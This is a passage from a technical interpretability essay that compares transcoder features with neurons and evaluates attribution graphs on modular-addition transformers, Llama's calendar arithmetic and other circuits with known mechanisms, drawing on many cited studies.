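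This selection favours features whose decoders resemble the neurons' own, so high decoder similarity is partly a result of the selection. The inputs that the features respond to are better evidence. Of the 87 features in the third transcoder, 63 had decoder similarities above 0.7, and their operand plots, over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons. In ordinary text, the neuron's activation also predicted well when the feature would be active.

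The other 24 features had less similar decoders and quite different encoders. Only 10 of them were active on the addition prompts, and none of these had an operand plot that closely matched a single neuron's. Their activations could be predicted, but only by combining all 28 neurons.

To see which features mattered, Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted their contributions from the MLP output and measured Llama's accuracy:

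| Removed from layer 18 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |

Removing the 87 features did almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder had captured most of the neurons' output. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 weaker features as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no effect, even when the change was made up to four times as strong.

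The table does not fully support that reading. Removing the 63 features lowers performance by 19 percentage points, and removing the 24 weaker features as well lowers it by another 45. The drop to 30.6% therefore comes from removing the whole set, not the neuron features alone. The weaker features may help compute the sum, and Llama may be able to do without them only while the stronger features are present. They could still be artefacts in the sense that the transcoder divides the neurons' computation differently from the network.

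The ablations mainly test what a feature writes. The match between encoders and operand plots adds evidence about what it reads, and a feature that also reads what a real neuron reads is much more likely to be part of the mechanism.

### What transcoders can do that neurons cannot

Transcoders reconstruct the layer's output better than a pruned set of neurons does. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than with transcoders, although the FVU was still higher. Part of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions. But the lower KL divergence was achieved with a trained correction, so this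 was not quite a test of raw neurons.

Transcoders have a clearer advantage in detecting word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs, such as "social security", and for each pair chose the single early-layer unit that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated this unit contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases for Gemma's transcoders, but almost never for neurons. This advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the rate was only 2.6% with an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% with one trained using a modified loss.

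A transcoder can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted". One transcoder had features that responded most strongly only to "red". One such feature's decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its nearest neuron and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four, so the feature seems to combine neurons whose meanings overlap at "red". A different transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features in its graph for this prompt.

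Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combined features. Their main results come from dense models (which use all their parameters on every token) and mostly from per-layer transcoders. They studied only strong neuron activations, although they suspect weak ones can be just as interpretable. They also relied on automated measures of interpretability. The Jacobian comparison covers only small changes to the input, so it does not show how features would behave under larger interventions.

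### Neurons as the baseline for modular addition

The argument for reading neurons directly is stronger in the modular-addition network than in a language model. Each ReLU neuron has one input direction and one output direction, so researchers don't need to split it by sign. Nanda and colleagues also found that most neurons each follow a single frequency. A researcher could draw a graph from the 512 neurons with no reconstruction error and label each neuron with its operand plot.

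A transcoder that copied these neurons would recover the mechanism and should get full credit for it, but it would not improve on the neurons. To improve on them, a transcoder would need to describe the same computation with fewer active units, for example by replacing the 44 neurons at frequency 14 with five features, as in the worked graph for 20 + 100.

The neuron baseline can itself be made sparser, as a calculation with the idealised neurons shows. If a neuron's phase is an angle δ away from the one that would make it most active, its activation is proportional to cos δ, and its effect on the right answer's logit to

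$$\cos\delta\,\cos 2\delta$$

This is positive only when δ is below 45°, or when the activation is above about 71% of the maximum for that frequency, so the weaker half of the active neurons lower the score of the right answer. If a researcher removed them, each frequency's wave would still peak at the right answer but would be √2 times too strong. The FVU would be about 0.17, and dividing the output by √2 would remove the error. This resembles the result for Gemma, where pruned neurons reconstructed the output badly until a linear map corrected them.

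The researcher would have to prune each frequency group separately, because a TopK rule for the whole layer would favour the circles on which the two numbers sit close together. For 20 + 100, with 44 evenly spaced neurons for each key frequency, none of the 35 most active neurons would have frequency 42. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons in such comparisons, which would include all five frequencies in this example.

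The cosine test also needs care, because a lookup-table feature can pass it. Such a feature mixes all five frequencies, so its similarity to any single neuron is usually low (about 0.52 for 20 + 100 in the idealised network). But 58 and 62 sit nearly opposite each other on three of the circles, so most of the remaining signal for 58 + 62 is at frequency 52. The table's feature for that pair has a similarity of about 0.75 to a neuron at that frequency, for both encoder and decoder. It would count as a neuron feature under either threshold, and only its operand plot would show that it belongs to a lookup table.

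## Whether sparse features can express a Fourier computation

Sparse dictionaries rely on the assumption that a layer uses only a few of its features on any one input. This is plausible for a language model, since most of what the model has learned is irrelevant to a sentence about Texas. But the modular-addition network uses both the cosine and the sine at all five key frequencies for every pair of numbers, so the same ten quantities matter on every input.

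The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the assumptions behind sparse dictionaries and what goes wrong when those assumptions don't hold. One assumption is that each feature is a single direction. A circle spans two directions, but a dictionary may represent it with many narrow features, each covering a small part of the circle. The survey cites circles for days, months and years in language models, so the problem isn't confined to arithmetic.

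The three views of attribution graphs lead to different expectations. If the graphs find real mechanisms, a researcher should be able to merge a transcoder's features into groups that recover each circle. Olah is concerned that some features would be specific to particular pairs of numbers. The work on neurons suggests that many features would copy the network's own neurons.

### How sparse a faithful description can be

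Sparse features can express a Fourier computation, at least in an idealised network with uniform attention. The worked graph for 20 + 100 represented frequency 14 with five features whose phases were evenly spaced. Representing all five frequencies this way takes 25 features, of which 10 to 15 are active on any input pair.

Five is the smallest number of evenly spaced phases that works. With four, the doubled output phases are all 0° or 180°, so the features can write a cosine but not a sine. With three, part of the output follows the original angle instead of the doubled one. With five, the strongest unwanted wave turns at eight times the original angle and is only 3/63 as strong as the wanted one. Adding up the squares of the unwanted waves gives the error:

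$$\text{FVU}\approx\left(\tfrac{3}{63}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{3}{143}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{3}{323}\right)^2+\cdots\approx 0.003$$

A dozen active features is few compared with the 88 per token in the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained. But each of these features is active on about half of all pairs, which is unusual for a sparse dictionary, and a lookup table would need only one active feature per pair. It is therefore unclear whether training would produce the faithful solution or a sparser one.

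With fewer than five active features, a transcoder cannot give each frequency its own feature. With exactly five, it could in principle use one narrow slice per circle, and 32 slices per circle would leave an error of about 1.3%. But an ordinary TopK rule would not pick one slice from each circle, because two neighbouring slices on a strong circle would both have higher activations than the best slice on a weak one.

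### A crosscoder on the modular-addition transformer

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder or a parameter decomposition (which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations) on a modular-addition transformer, or a full attribution-graph test of one. An informal attempt may exist outside the research papers.

The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which describes crosscoders trained on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. These crosscoders were trained with an extra penalty on features that combine at the same neuron.

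To calculate the penalty, take one neuron and one input. Feature j, with activation $u_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, contributes $u_j\,(w_n\cdot d_j)$ to the input of neuron n, where $w_n$ holds the neuron's input weights. The feature with the largest contribution in absolute value is the dominant one, i. The penalty is the average size of all the other contributions, multiplied by a strength λ:

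$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,n,\,j\neq i}\,\big|u_j\,(w_n\cdot d_j)\big|$$

The motive comes from research on compact proofs, where an explanation of a network is better if it allows a shorter proof of the network's performance. If one feature dominates each neuron, a proof can cover features one at a time instead of covering their combinations.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. There, a high share for the dominant feature cost little in reconstruction:

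| Dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none |
| 60% | almost none |
| 80% (λ = 1,000) | about 20% |
| 92% (λ = 2,000) | about 25% |

In the modular-addition network, the loss rose sharply once the share passed 60%. According to the appendix, this happens because each neuron needs at least one sine and one cosine, and the two carry independent information.

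The running example shows why both are necessary. Let X and Y be the averages of the two numbers' cosines and sines at frequency 14, which for 20 and 100 are −0.88 and 0.39. With uniform attention, a neuron with phase φ receives

$$2X\cos\phi-2Y\sin\phi$$

At a phase of 216°, the cosine part is 1.42 and the sine part is 0.46, for a total of 1.88. At 288°, the parts are −0.54 and 0.74, which nearly cancel to leave 0.20. Keeping only the larger part would raise this neuron's input from 0.20 to 0.74. As long as the features are the cosine and the sine themselves, any penalty that pushes one feature's share towards 100% will cause errors like this.

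However, this explanation does not predict a limit of 60%. Averaged over all angles and phases, the larger of the two parts makes up

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{4\ln 2}{\pi^2}\approx 78\%$$

of the total. Neurons that mix frequencies would lower this figure, and a dictionary of narrow slices could raise it. With one active slice per circle, each single-frequency neuron would receive input from only one feature. The sharp rise in loss suggests that the crosscoders did not find such a solution, but the appendix gives only the trade-off curve and doesn't describe the features.

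The contrast with the language model is also smaller than the reconstruction losses suggest. At λ = 1,000, the loss was only about 20% higher than without the penalty, but the penalised crosscoder in the language model's second layer preserved half as much of the model's performance as the unpenalised one.

This experiment is good evidence that the modular-addition network depends heavily on combining features, but it doesn't show that a transcoder would fail. The crosscoders reconstruct the same activations that they read, including those after the MLP layer, so they can describe the layer's result without computing it. The penalty concerns how their features combine inside the network's original neurons. A transcoder like those Dunefsky and colleagues trained replaces those neurons, and one of its features can read the cosine and the sine together through a single encoder direction, as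 a neuron does.

### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier method, *The Local Interaction Basis*, produced a graph of modular-addition transformers. It rotates each layer's activations into new directions instead of learning a sparse dictionary. The method allows no more features than the layer has dimensions, and all of them can be active at once, so it can represent sines and cosines that matter on every input.

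The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each earlier layer, it first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. It discards directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then uses the Jacobian to find the directions that most affect the next layer, and discards those with no effect. An edge in the graph measures how much one feature contributes to another, averaged over the whole dataset, so the graph describes the network in general rather than its computation on one prompt.

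The tests covered five transformers trained to add modulo 113 from different random starts. PCA alone was the baseline:

| Test | Local Interaction Basis | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features in the middle layer, all five networks | 3 | about 14 |
| Features at least 90% explained by one Fourier term, for each network | 14, 13, 18, 16, 13 | 16, 13, 18, 16, 5 |
| Networks in which it needed fewer edges across attention | 5 | 0 |
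| Networks in which it needed fewer edges across the MLP layer | 3 | 2 |

The second row counts the ten most important features in each layer. The method's advantage there comes entirely from the fifth network, so it did not reliably separate frequencies better than PCA. It was better than PCA at leaving out directions the network does not use.

In the simplest of the five networks, the most important frequencies were 49, 38 and 36, and a clustering algorithm mostly put features of different frequencies into different groups. This network was hand-picked and the setting was hand-tuned, and results from the other networks were less clear. The labels also left out phases, so the graph could not show whether the phases followed the doubling rule. The method brought no substantial improvement on language models.

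So dropping the sparsity requirement does not guarantee one frequency per feature. One possible reason is that the method has little basis for separating two frequencies that have similar influence on the next layer, and a direction that mixes them would work almost as well.

### Criteria for a correct explanation

A test of transcoders on this network should not use reconstruction error as its main criterion. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs of sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no run recovered the full set of features.

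Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer a more principled starting point. They treat the network and its explanation as two programs with the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, such as the cosine of an angle, and another translates back. They then set four conditions, each of which may fail on at most a small fraction ε of inputs:

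| | The results match | The network's answer survives the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One step on its own | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps up to that point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The conditions in the second row are there because small errors can build up from step to step. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original evidence for the Fourier algorithm resembled the conditions in the first row but included nothing like those in the second.

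They tested that algorithm as three steps: encoding the two numbers, combining their angles, and comparing the result with every possible answer. It met all four conditions with ε = 0.000335. There were no mismatches, and ε is the upper end of a confidence interval, the value that about 8,940 inputs without an error, or 70% of all pairs, would give.

The result depends on what counts as a match. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two intermediate results as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible score. A likely reason is that the expected waves explain only 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' output along the ten key directions. For waves of height 1, that implies typical errors of 0.1 to 0.2, so all ten rounded values would hardly ever agree. A test of transcoders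 should therefore report how close the values are as well as whether they match.

These conditions would catch the skipped step that Lange and colleagues found in their Boolean network. The second layer of that CLT had no active features, so on its own it would always output 0. The correct output is 1 for 4 of the 16 inputs, so the CLT would fail component equivalence with ε = 0.25.

If the MLP layer counted as one step, replacing it with a lookup table would perfectly meet all four of Palumbo and colleagues' conditions, because the table gives the right output for every pair. They describe the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They also propose, but did not test, a stricter condition that the explanation must translate into a network with the same architecture and number of parameters. This would rule out the table, but also the faithful description with 25 features. The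 better remedy is to add criteria based on the computation inside the layer and its behavior on altered inputs.

### Four marks

Before training any transcoder, the researcher should find the network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues did this by applying a Fourier transform to the weights between the neurons and the logits and keeping the frequencies with more than trivial strength. The researcher can then score the transcoder on four things. The expected values below are derived for an idealised network with uniform attention and five equally strong frequencies:

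| Mark | Copied neurons | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of a feature's output on one frequency | 1 | about 0.2 |
| Output phase is twice the input phase | yes | yes |
| Effect of removing frequency 14 from the layer's input | only that wave disappears from the logits | the logits usually still contain that wave |
| Similarity to the original Jacobian | 1 | 0.2 |

**Key frequencies.** *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) uses a score called the inverse participation ratio to measure how much a neuron's weights concentrate on one frequency. A version for transcoder features adds up the squares of each frequency's share of the strength in a feature's virtual weights. A feature with a single frequency scores 1, while the table's feature for 20 and 100 scores 0.22.

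Another possible score, from *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), is the share of the variance in the features' activations that depends only on a + b. A correct feature can score far below 1. An idealised neuron scores only 0.11, because most of its variation comes from a and b separately and from their difference. A lookup feature for two different numbers scores 0.02. The score is more useful for the combined output of a frequency group, which should reach 1 in a Clock and about 0.81 in a Pizza.

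The two phase rules that Yip and colleagues tested on neurons, doubling and even spacing, should also hold for a transcoder's features. But the doubling rule can't distinguish a lookup table from a Fourier computation. A lookup feature's encoder stores half the combined angle on each circle and its decoder writes the full angle, so the feature satisfies the rule at all five frequencies. The phase test should count only for features that have already passed the frequency test.

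To ablate by frequency, the researcher removes one frequency from the MLP layer's input in both the original network and the replacement model, then compares how the logits change. In a second version, the researcher leaves the input alone and subtracts one group of features from the original MLP output, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for addition in Llama. If the features are grouped correctly, only the wave at that group's frequency should shrink.

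Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of removing a frequency. In the idealised network, removing frequency 52 cuts the lead of 7 over 23 from 2.41 to 0.76, but 7 still wins. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) reports a similar result for recurrent networks trained on modular addition. Removing any single frequency did little harm, but performance collapsed as more were removed. The test should therefore measure loss and remove frequencies in combination as well as one at a time.

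The test also needs a comparison with random frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* provides a template, using networks that add modulo 31. It ranks frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights and keeps only the top few, then does the same with randomly chosen frequencies, averaging the results over 20 draws per network. Networks trained in the usual way needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy.

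**Altered activations.** The last test uses inputs that no pair of numbers produces. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* creates such inputs by replacing each number's embedding with a point on a single circle, which can lie between the points for two numbers, while leaving the trained weights unchanged. The researcher could then change one number's angle gradually and compare the outputs of the original MLP layer and the transcoder, along with their Jacobians at the ordinary inputs. This test applies what Palumbo and colleagues call component equivalence to a wider range of inputs, so it can detect a lookup table that is perfect on the original 12,769 pairs.

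### Controls and settings

The evaluation should score the raw neurons on the same metrics as the transcoder's features. The real network is messier than the idealised one, so the neurons' scores show how well a faithful description can do. The comparison should also include neurons pruned to the transcoder's L0.

A second control is a copy of the network saved early in training, while it still relies on memorised pairs. A transcoder trained on this copy should score much lower on the frequency and phase marks. If it shows the same clean circles as the transcoder for the finished network, the method is probably adding structure that the early network lacks.

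The test also needs several networks and, for each one, several transcoders trained from different random starts. A single run can create an apparent advantage, as happened with the fifth network in the Local Interaction Basis tests.

Width and L0 should vary independently, because their combination determines which solutions are possible:

| Features active per input (TopK) | What the derivations predict |
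|---|---|
| 1 | Reconstruction can be perfect only with a lookup table, which needs 6,441 features |
| 5 | One slice per circle is possible in principle, but ordinary TopK would not select it |
| 10 | The smallest number that allows an exact match to the Jacobian |
| 15 | Enough for 25 faithful features with an error of about 0.3% |
| About 256 | Enough to copy the neurons |

Suitable widths would be 512, 4,096 and 8,192. At an L0 of 1, a large drop in error between the last two would suggest a lookup table, because only the widest dictionary has room for one. The more informative test would use the widest dictionary at an L0 of about 15, where it has room for both the table and the faithful features. The researcher should train at this setting with and without Jacobian matching, and keep some pairs out of the transcoder's training data to detect memorisation.

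Testing whether a CLT skips steps also requires a network with two MLP layers. One option is to train a network to add three numbers, then block the connection between the layers to confirm that the second depends on the first.

Palumbo and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer that could serve instead. It decides with 99.76% accuracy whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The first layer combines the symbols into clauses, and the second uses only 34 of its 512 MLP neurons to check the clauses against possible values of the variables. Replacing the first layer with their description of it changed the answer on about 4% of formulas. Their account of the second layer's neurons is less exact, with an ε of 0.18. A researcher could train per-layer transcoders and a CLT on this network and check whether both represent the clauses as an intermediate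 step. If only the CLT's graph linked the symbols directly to the answer, that would be strong evidence that the CLT omits a step the network performs.

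## Whether a toy-model result says anything about audits of language models

An audit of a language model looks for problems that its outputs may not reveal, such as a bad reason behind a right answer, or an explanation that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Attribution graphs are appealing for this because they describe the computation as well as the output. But nobody fully knows the algorithms a large language model uses, so an auditor cannot tell how often the graphs are wrong. Graphs of a tiny arithmetic network can be checked against its known algorithm, but whether that would help the auditor is debatable.

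### The case for arithmetic

Other ways to evaluate a tool are less reliable than they seem. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) tests its method on three language tasks for which researchers had found circuits by hand, and calls such circuits an "imperfect reference standard". In one of these tasks, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and metric find different sets of attention heads on this task, and that none recovers the whole known circuit. Errors in either the methods or the reference circuit could explain the mismatch.

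Modular addition provides a more precise standard because its answers are exact, a researcher can run every input, and several groups agree on the core of the mechanism. The network is about 35,000 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter language model, so a researcher can feasibly train many copies and many transcoders for each copy.

The main reason to think a toy-model result bears on audits of language models is that circuit tracing is a general method. Nothing in its equations is specific to language, and Ameisen and colleagues use the same procedure for sums and for acronyms. If a transcoder represented a rotation as a lookup table in a network whose algorithm is known, and nobody could explain why, we would have no grounds for assuming that transcoders do better in Claude, where the mistake would be much harder to notice.

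### The case against

A failure might have a known reason, though, because modular addition is harder than language in some respects and easier in others:

| | Modular-addition network | Language model | Effect on a transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | The same ten quantities matter on every input | Most features are irrelevant to any one input | Harder |
| Data | 12,769 inputs, repeated many times | Mostly new text | Harder, because memorising can pay |
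| Superposition | Little need for it | Probably common | Easier |
| Depth | One MLP layer | Dozens of MLP layers | Easier, because there is no step to skip |
| Range | One task | Very many tasks | Easier |

A good method could fail on the toy model because some conditions are harder than in a language model, but others are easier, which limits what a success would mean. For instance, five circles take up only ten of the residual stream's 128 dimensions, so the network has room to keep them all separate. Researchers developed sparse dictionaries largely to separate features that share neurons, but most neurons in this network already follow a single frequency. A transcoder could therefore do well by preserving features that are already separate, which is easier than separating mixed ones.

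*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a more general concern, that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. The modular-addition network learned its mechanism through ordinary training, but from data that looks nothing like text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) similarly consider it unclear whether the arithmetic algorithms found in small specialised networks extend to large general-purpose ones. There is now a fair amount of evidence on this question.

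### Circles in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a as a combination of a straight line and several circles, which they call a generalised helix:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

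The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix of fitted coefficients. To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, inserted an activation for the correct number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 8.34 with the real activation, 7.21 with the fitted helix, 6.13 with a PCA fit that had the same number of components, and 3.09 with a polynomial fit.

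According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds roughly as a Clock does. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. GPT-J could answer 80% of the prompts with just 1% of the neurons kept and the rest set to their averages.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J's MLP layers get from two helices to one. They suspect, but have not shown, that the layers use the trigonometric identities for adding angles. Those identities require multiplying sines and cosines, and accounts of the modular-addition network disagree most about how it does this multiplication. Yip and colleagues have worked out how the neurons do it in some small networks, so circuit tracing can be checked there on the step that is still unexplained in GPT-J. The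 helix also doesn't fully capture how GPT-J represents numbers, since it did worse than PCA on three of the five other tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, including integer division.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues give a different account of arithmetic in much the same models. They found that many of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B follow simple rules. On subtraction prompts, for example, one neuron is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule and many others each raise the score of the answer, 158, a little. They call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of sums.

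To test the idea, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that each rule covers. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6, which classified 91% of the neurons. They then switched off the neurons assigned to each rule, one rule at a time. On prompts that the rule covers, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and on other prompts it fell less. They see Fourier features as only part of the mechanism and acknowledge that they chose the rules themselves.

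The bag-of-heuristics and Fourier accounts can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum is odd follows both a simple rule and a wave of period 2. The accounts differ on how neurons combine. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron independently raises the right answer's score, whereas in a Fourier computation some active neurons lower it, as in the worked graph for 20 + 100. A researcher could therefore compare the accounts by counting how many active neurons in a language model lower the right answer's score.

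### Six months after August

The closest comparison with modular addition comes from questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, which might suggest that it adds them modulo 12.

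They located this step by training a method to find a small part of the residual stream whose contents can be swapped between prompts. For example, copying the month from a prompt about October into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the layer had begun combining the two inputs.

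Feucht and colleagues found evidence for the 14 by copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, where Llama then tended to answer 14. Across all months prompts, copying produced the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never made Llama name a month. The copied result was often right even when Llama's own answer was wrong. For prompts like "twenty months after October", the sum (here 30) was correct in 63% of cases.

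The extra hundred is expected when numbers are represented on circles. The periods in layer 18 are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 sit at the same point on every circle. The modular-addition network could not produce this effect, because each number has its own point on every circle.

Feucht and colleagues then tested the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to the part of the stream holding the sum. These are the neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with transcoder features. They make up 0.2% of the layer:

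| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

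Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons for their effect on addition, which partly explains the large drop in the first row. The drops on the other tasks are stronger evidence, as is the finding that separate searches for months and weekdays turned up only neurons from the same 28. Reversing the signs does more damage than removing the neurons, perhaps because it rotates each circle's output by half a turn, which points to a wrong answer rather than to no answer.

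The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group's combined output points to the right place on its circle. For example, when the task is to add four hours to 18:00, the period-5 neurons together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. This coordination resembles the frequency groups in the modular-addition network and is hard to explain if the neurons follow independent rules. But Llama's neurons multiply differently because each has two input directions instead of one. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read the current time mainly through one direction and the number of hours to add mainly through the other.

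Llama shares the toy network's circles and groups of neurons, but not its modulus or type of neuron. These similarities make a result on modular addition relevant to how language models add, but not to how they decide whether to refuse a request. The evidence is limited even for arithmetic, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, did not work out how it turns a sum of 14 into February, and think they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

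Their finding would also allow a test that the toy model cannot provide. At the last token, circles for the months do not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, well after Llama has computed the sum. A faithful graph for "six months after August" should therefore contain features for the sum, 14, between the inputs and February. A CLT could skip this step and link the inputs directly to February. Because the evidence for 14 did not come from transcoders, a researcher could use it to check whether CLTs skip steps in a real language model.

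### Other models with known circuits

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so it gives the most certain knowledge of the algorithm a model uses. A researcher can write a program with several steps in sequence to test connections between layers. But Gupta and colleagues warn that compiled weights are so unlike trained ones that methods tuned on them may not suit real networks. Their own benchmark uses transformers trained to follow a planted circuit, which have more natural weights.

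The correct circuit can be uncertain even when researchers planted it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three automatic methods on compiled transformers. In one of these transformers, whether a certain connection counted as part of the circuit depended on how it was removed. It could matter when replaced with zero but not when replaced with its value from another input, or the reverse. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference circuit was defined with the same kind of replacement that the method used. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods, so its software reports several checks instead of one score. For the same reason, researchers running a test on modular addition would need to choose their ablations in advance.

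Another limitation is the small number of test cases. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) aimed to train a program to locate circuits in models it wasn't trained on, and found that the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues had too few distinct cases for this. It added more, but still had only 25 for development and 16 for the final test.

Multi-digit addition is the task closest to modular addition that also has some of the features modular addition lacks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to add numbers of five or more digits. They call a model "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm, have tested every kind of edge case, and have found at most one error in a million answers.

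The difficulty is in carrying. The model writes its answer from left to right, so for 44444 + 55556 it has to produce the leading 1 of 100000 before any other digit. Whether that digit is 1 depends on the last pair, 4 + 6. Quirke and colleagues found that the model sorts each pair of digits into one of three cases:

- The pair adds up to 10 or more, so it definitely produces a carry.
- The pair adds up to exactly 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one.
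- The pair adds up to less than 9, so it cannot produce a carry.

In the example, the last pair definitely produces a carry and the other four pass it on. An earlier one-layer model could not pass a carry through three or more digits, but was still right about 99% of the time. All seven two-layer models that Quirke and colleagues trained used the same algorithm, despite differences in number of digits, random initialization and other settings.

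With random digits, a carry travels through all five places in about one sum in 22,000, and Quirke and colleagues added extra rare cases to the training data. Auditors often want to find rare behaviour, and these models are useful for testing whether a transcoder represents it. Modular addition doesn't allow the same test because no pair is rarer than any other.

Quirke and colleagues also copied an addition model into a larger network, which they trained to subtract as well. In one example, the larger network used 42 of the 48 copied components for addition and 40 for subtractions with a positive answer, so most were used for both. Such a network would test whether a transcoder can separate functions that share components. However, its algorithm is not fully known. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers combine the carry information using memorised pairs and triples, but they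 did not derive this from the weights.

| Test model | What it could test that modular addition cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | A multi-step program known exactly | Unnatural weights |
| Transformer trained around a planted circuit | Many different circuits in more natural weights | People chose the mechanisms, and there are few cases |
| Multi-digit addition | Steps across layers, rare cases and shared components | No full account of the MLP neurons |
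| Llama's calendar sums | An intermediate result in a real language model | Only part of the mechanism is known |

### Graphs as checks on reasoning

Researchers are already using attribution graphs to judge a language model's reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) use them to find mistakes in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and drew a graph for each step of reasoning. They then trained a classifier to tell wrong steps from right ones using statistics from the graphs, such as the number of active features and the density of connections.

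The scores below give the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 50:

| Task | Graph classifier | Best method without graphs | Graph classifier trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 45.8 to 61.6 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 55.1 to 69.6 |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 44.4 to 57.0 |

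The graphs contain information about errors, but the classifier hardly transfers between tasks. Even two kinds of calculation in the same model seem to fail in different ways, which is a reason to be cautious about applying a result from modular addition to language models. The scores are also too low for the classifier to work as an alarm. On Boolean logic, catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean flagging 79% of the right ones. Only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, so the classifier would flag about 400 right steps for every wrong one it caught.

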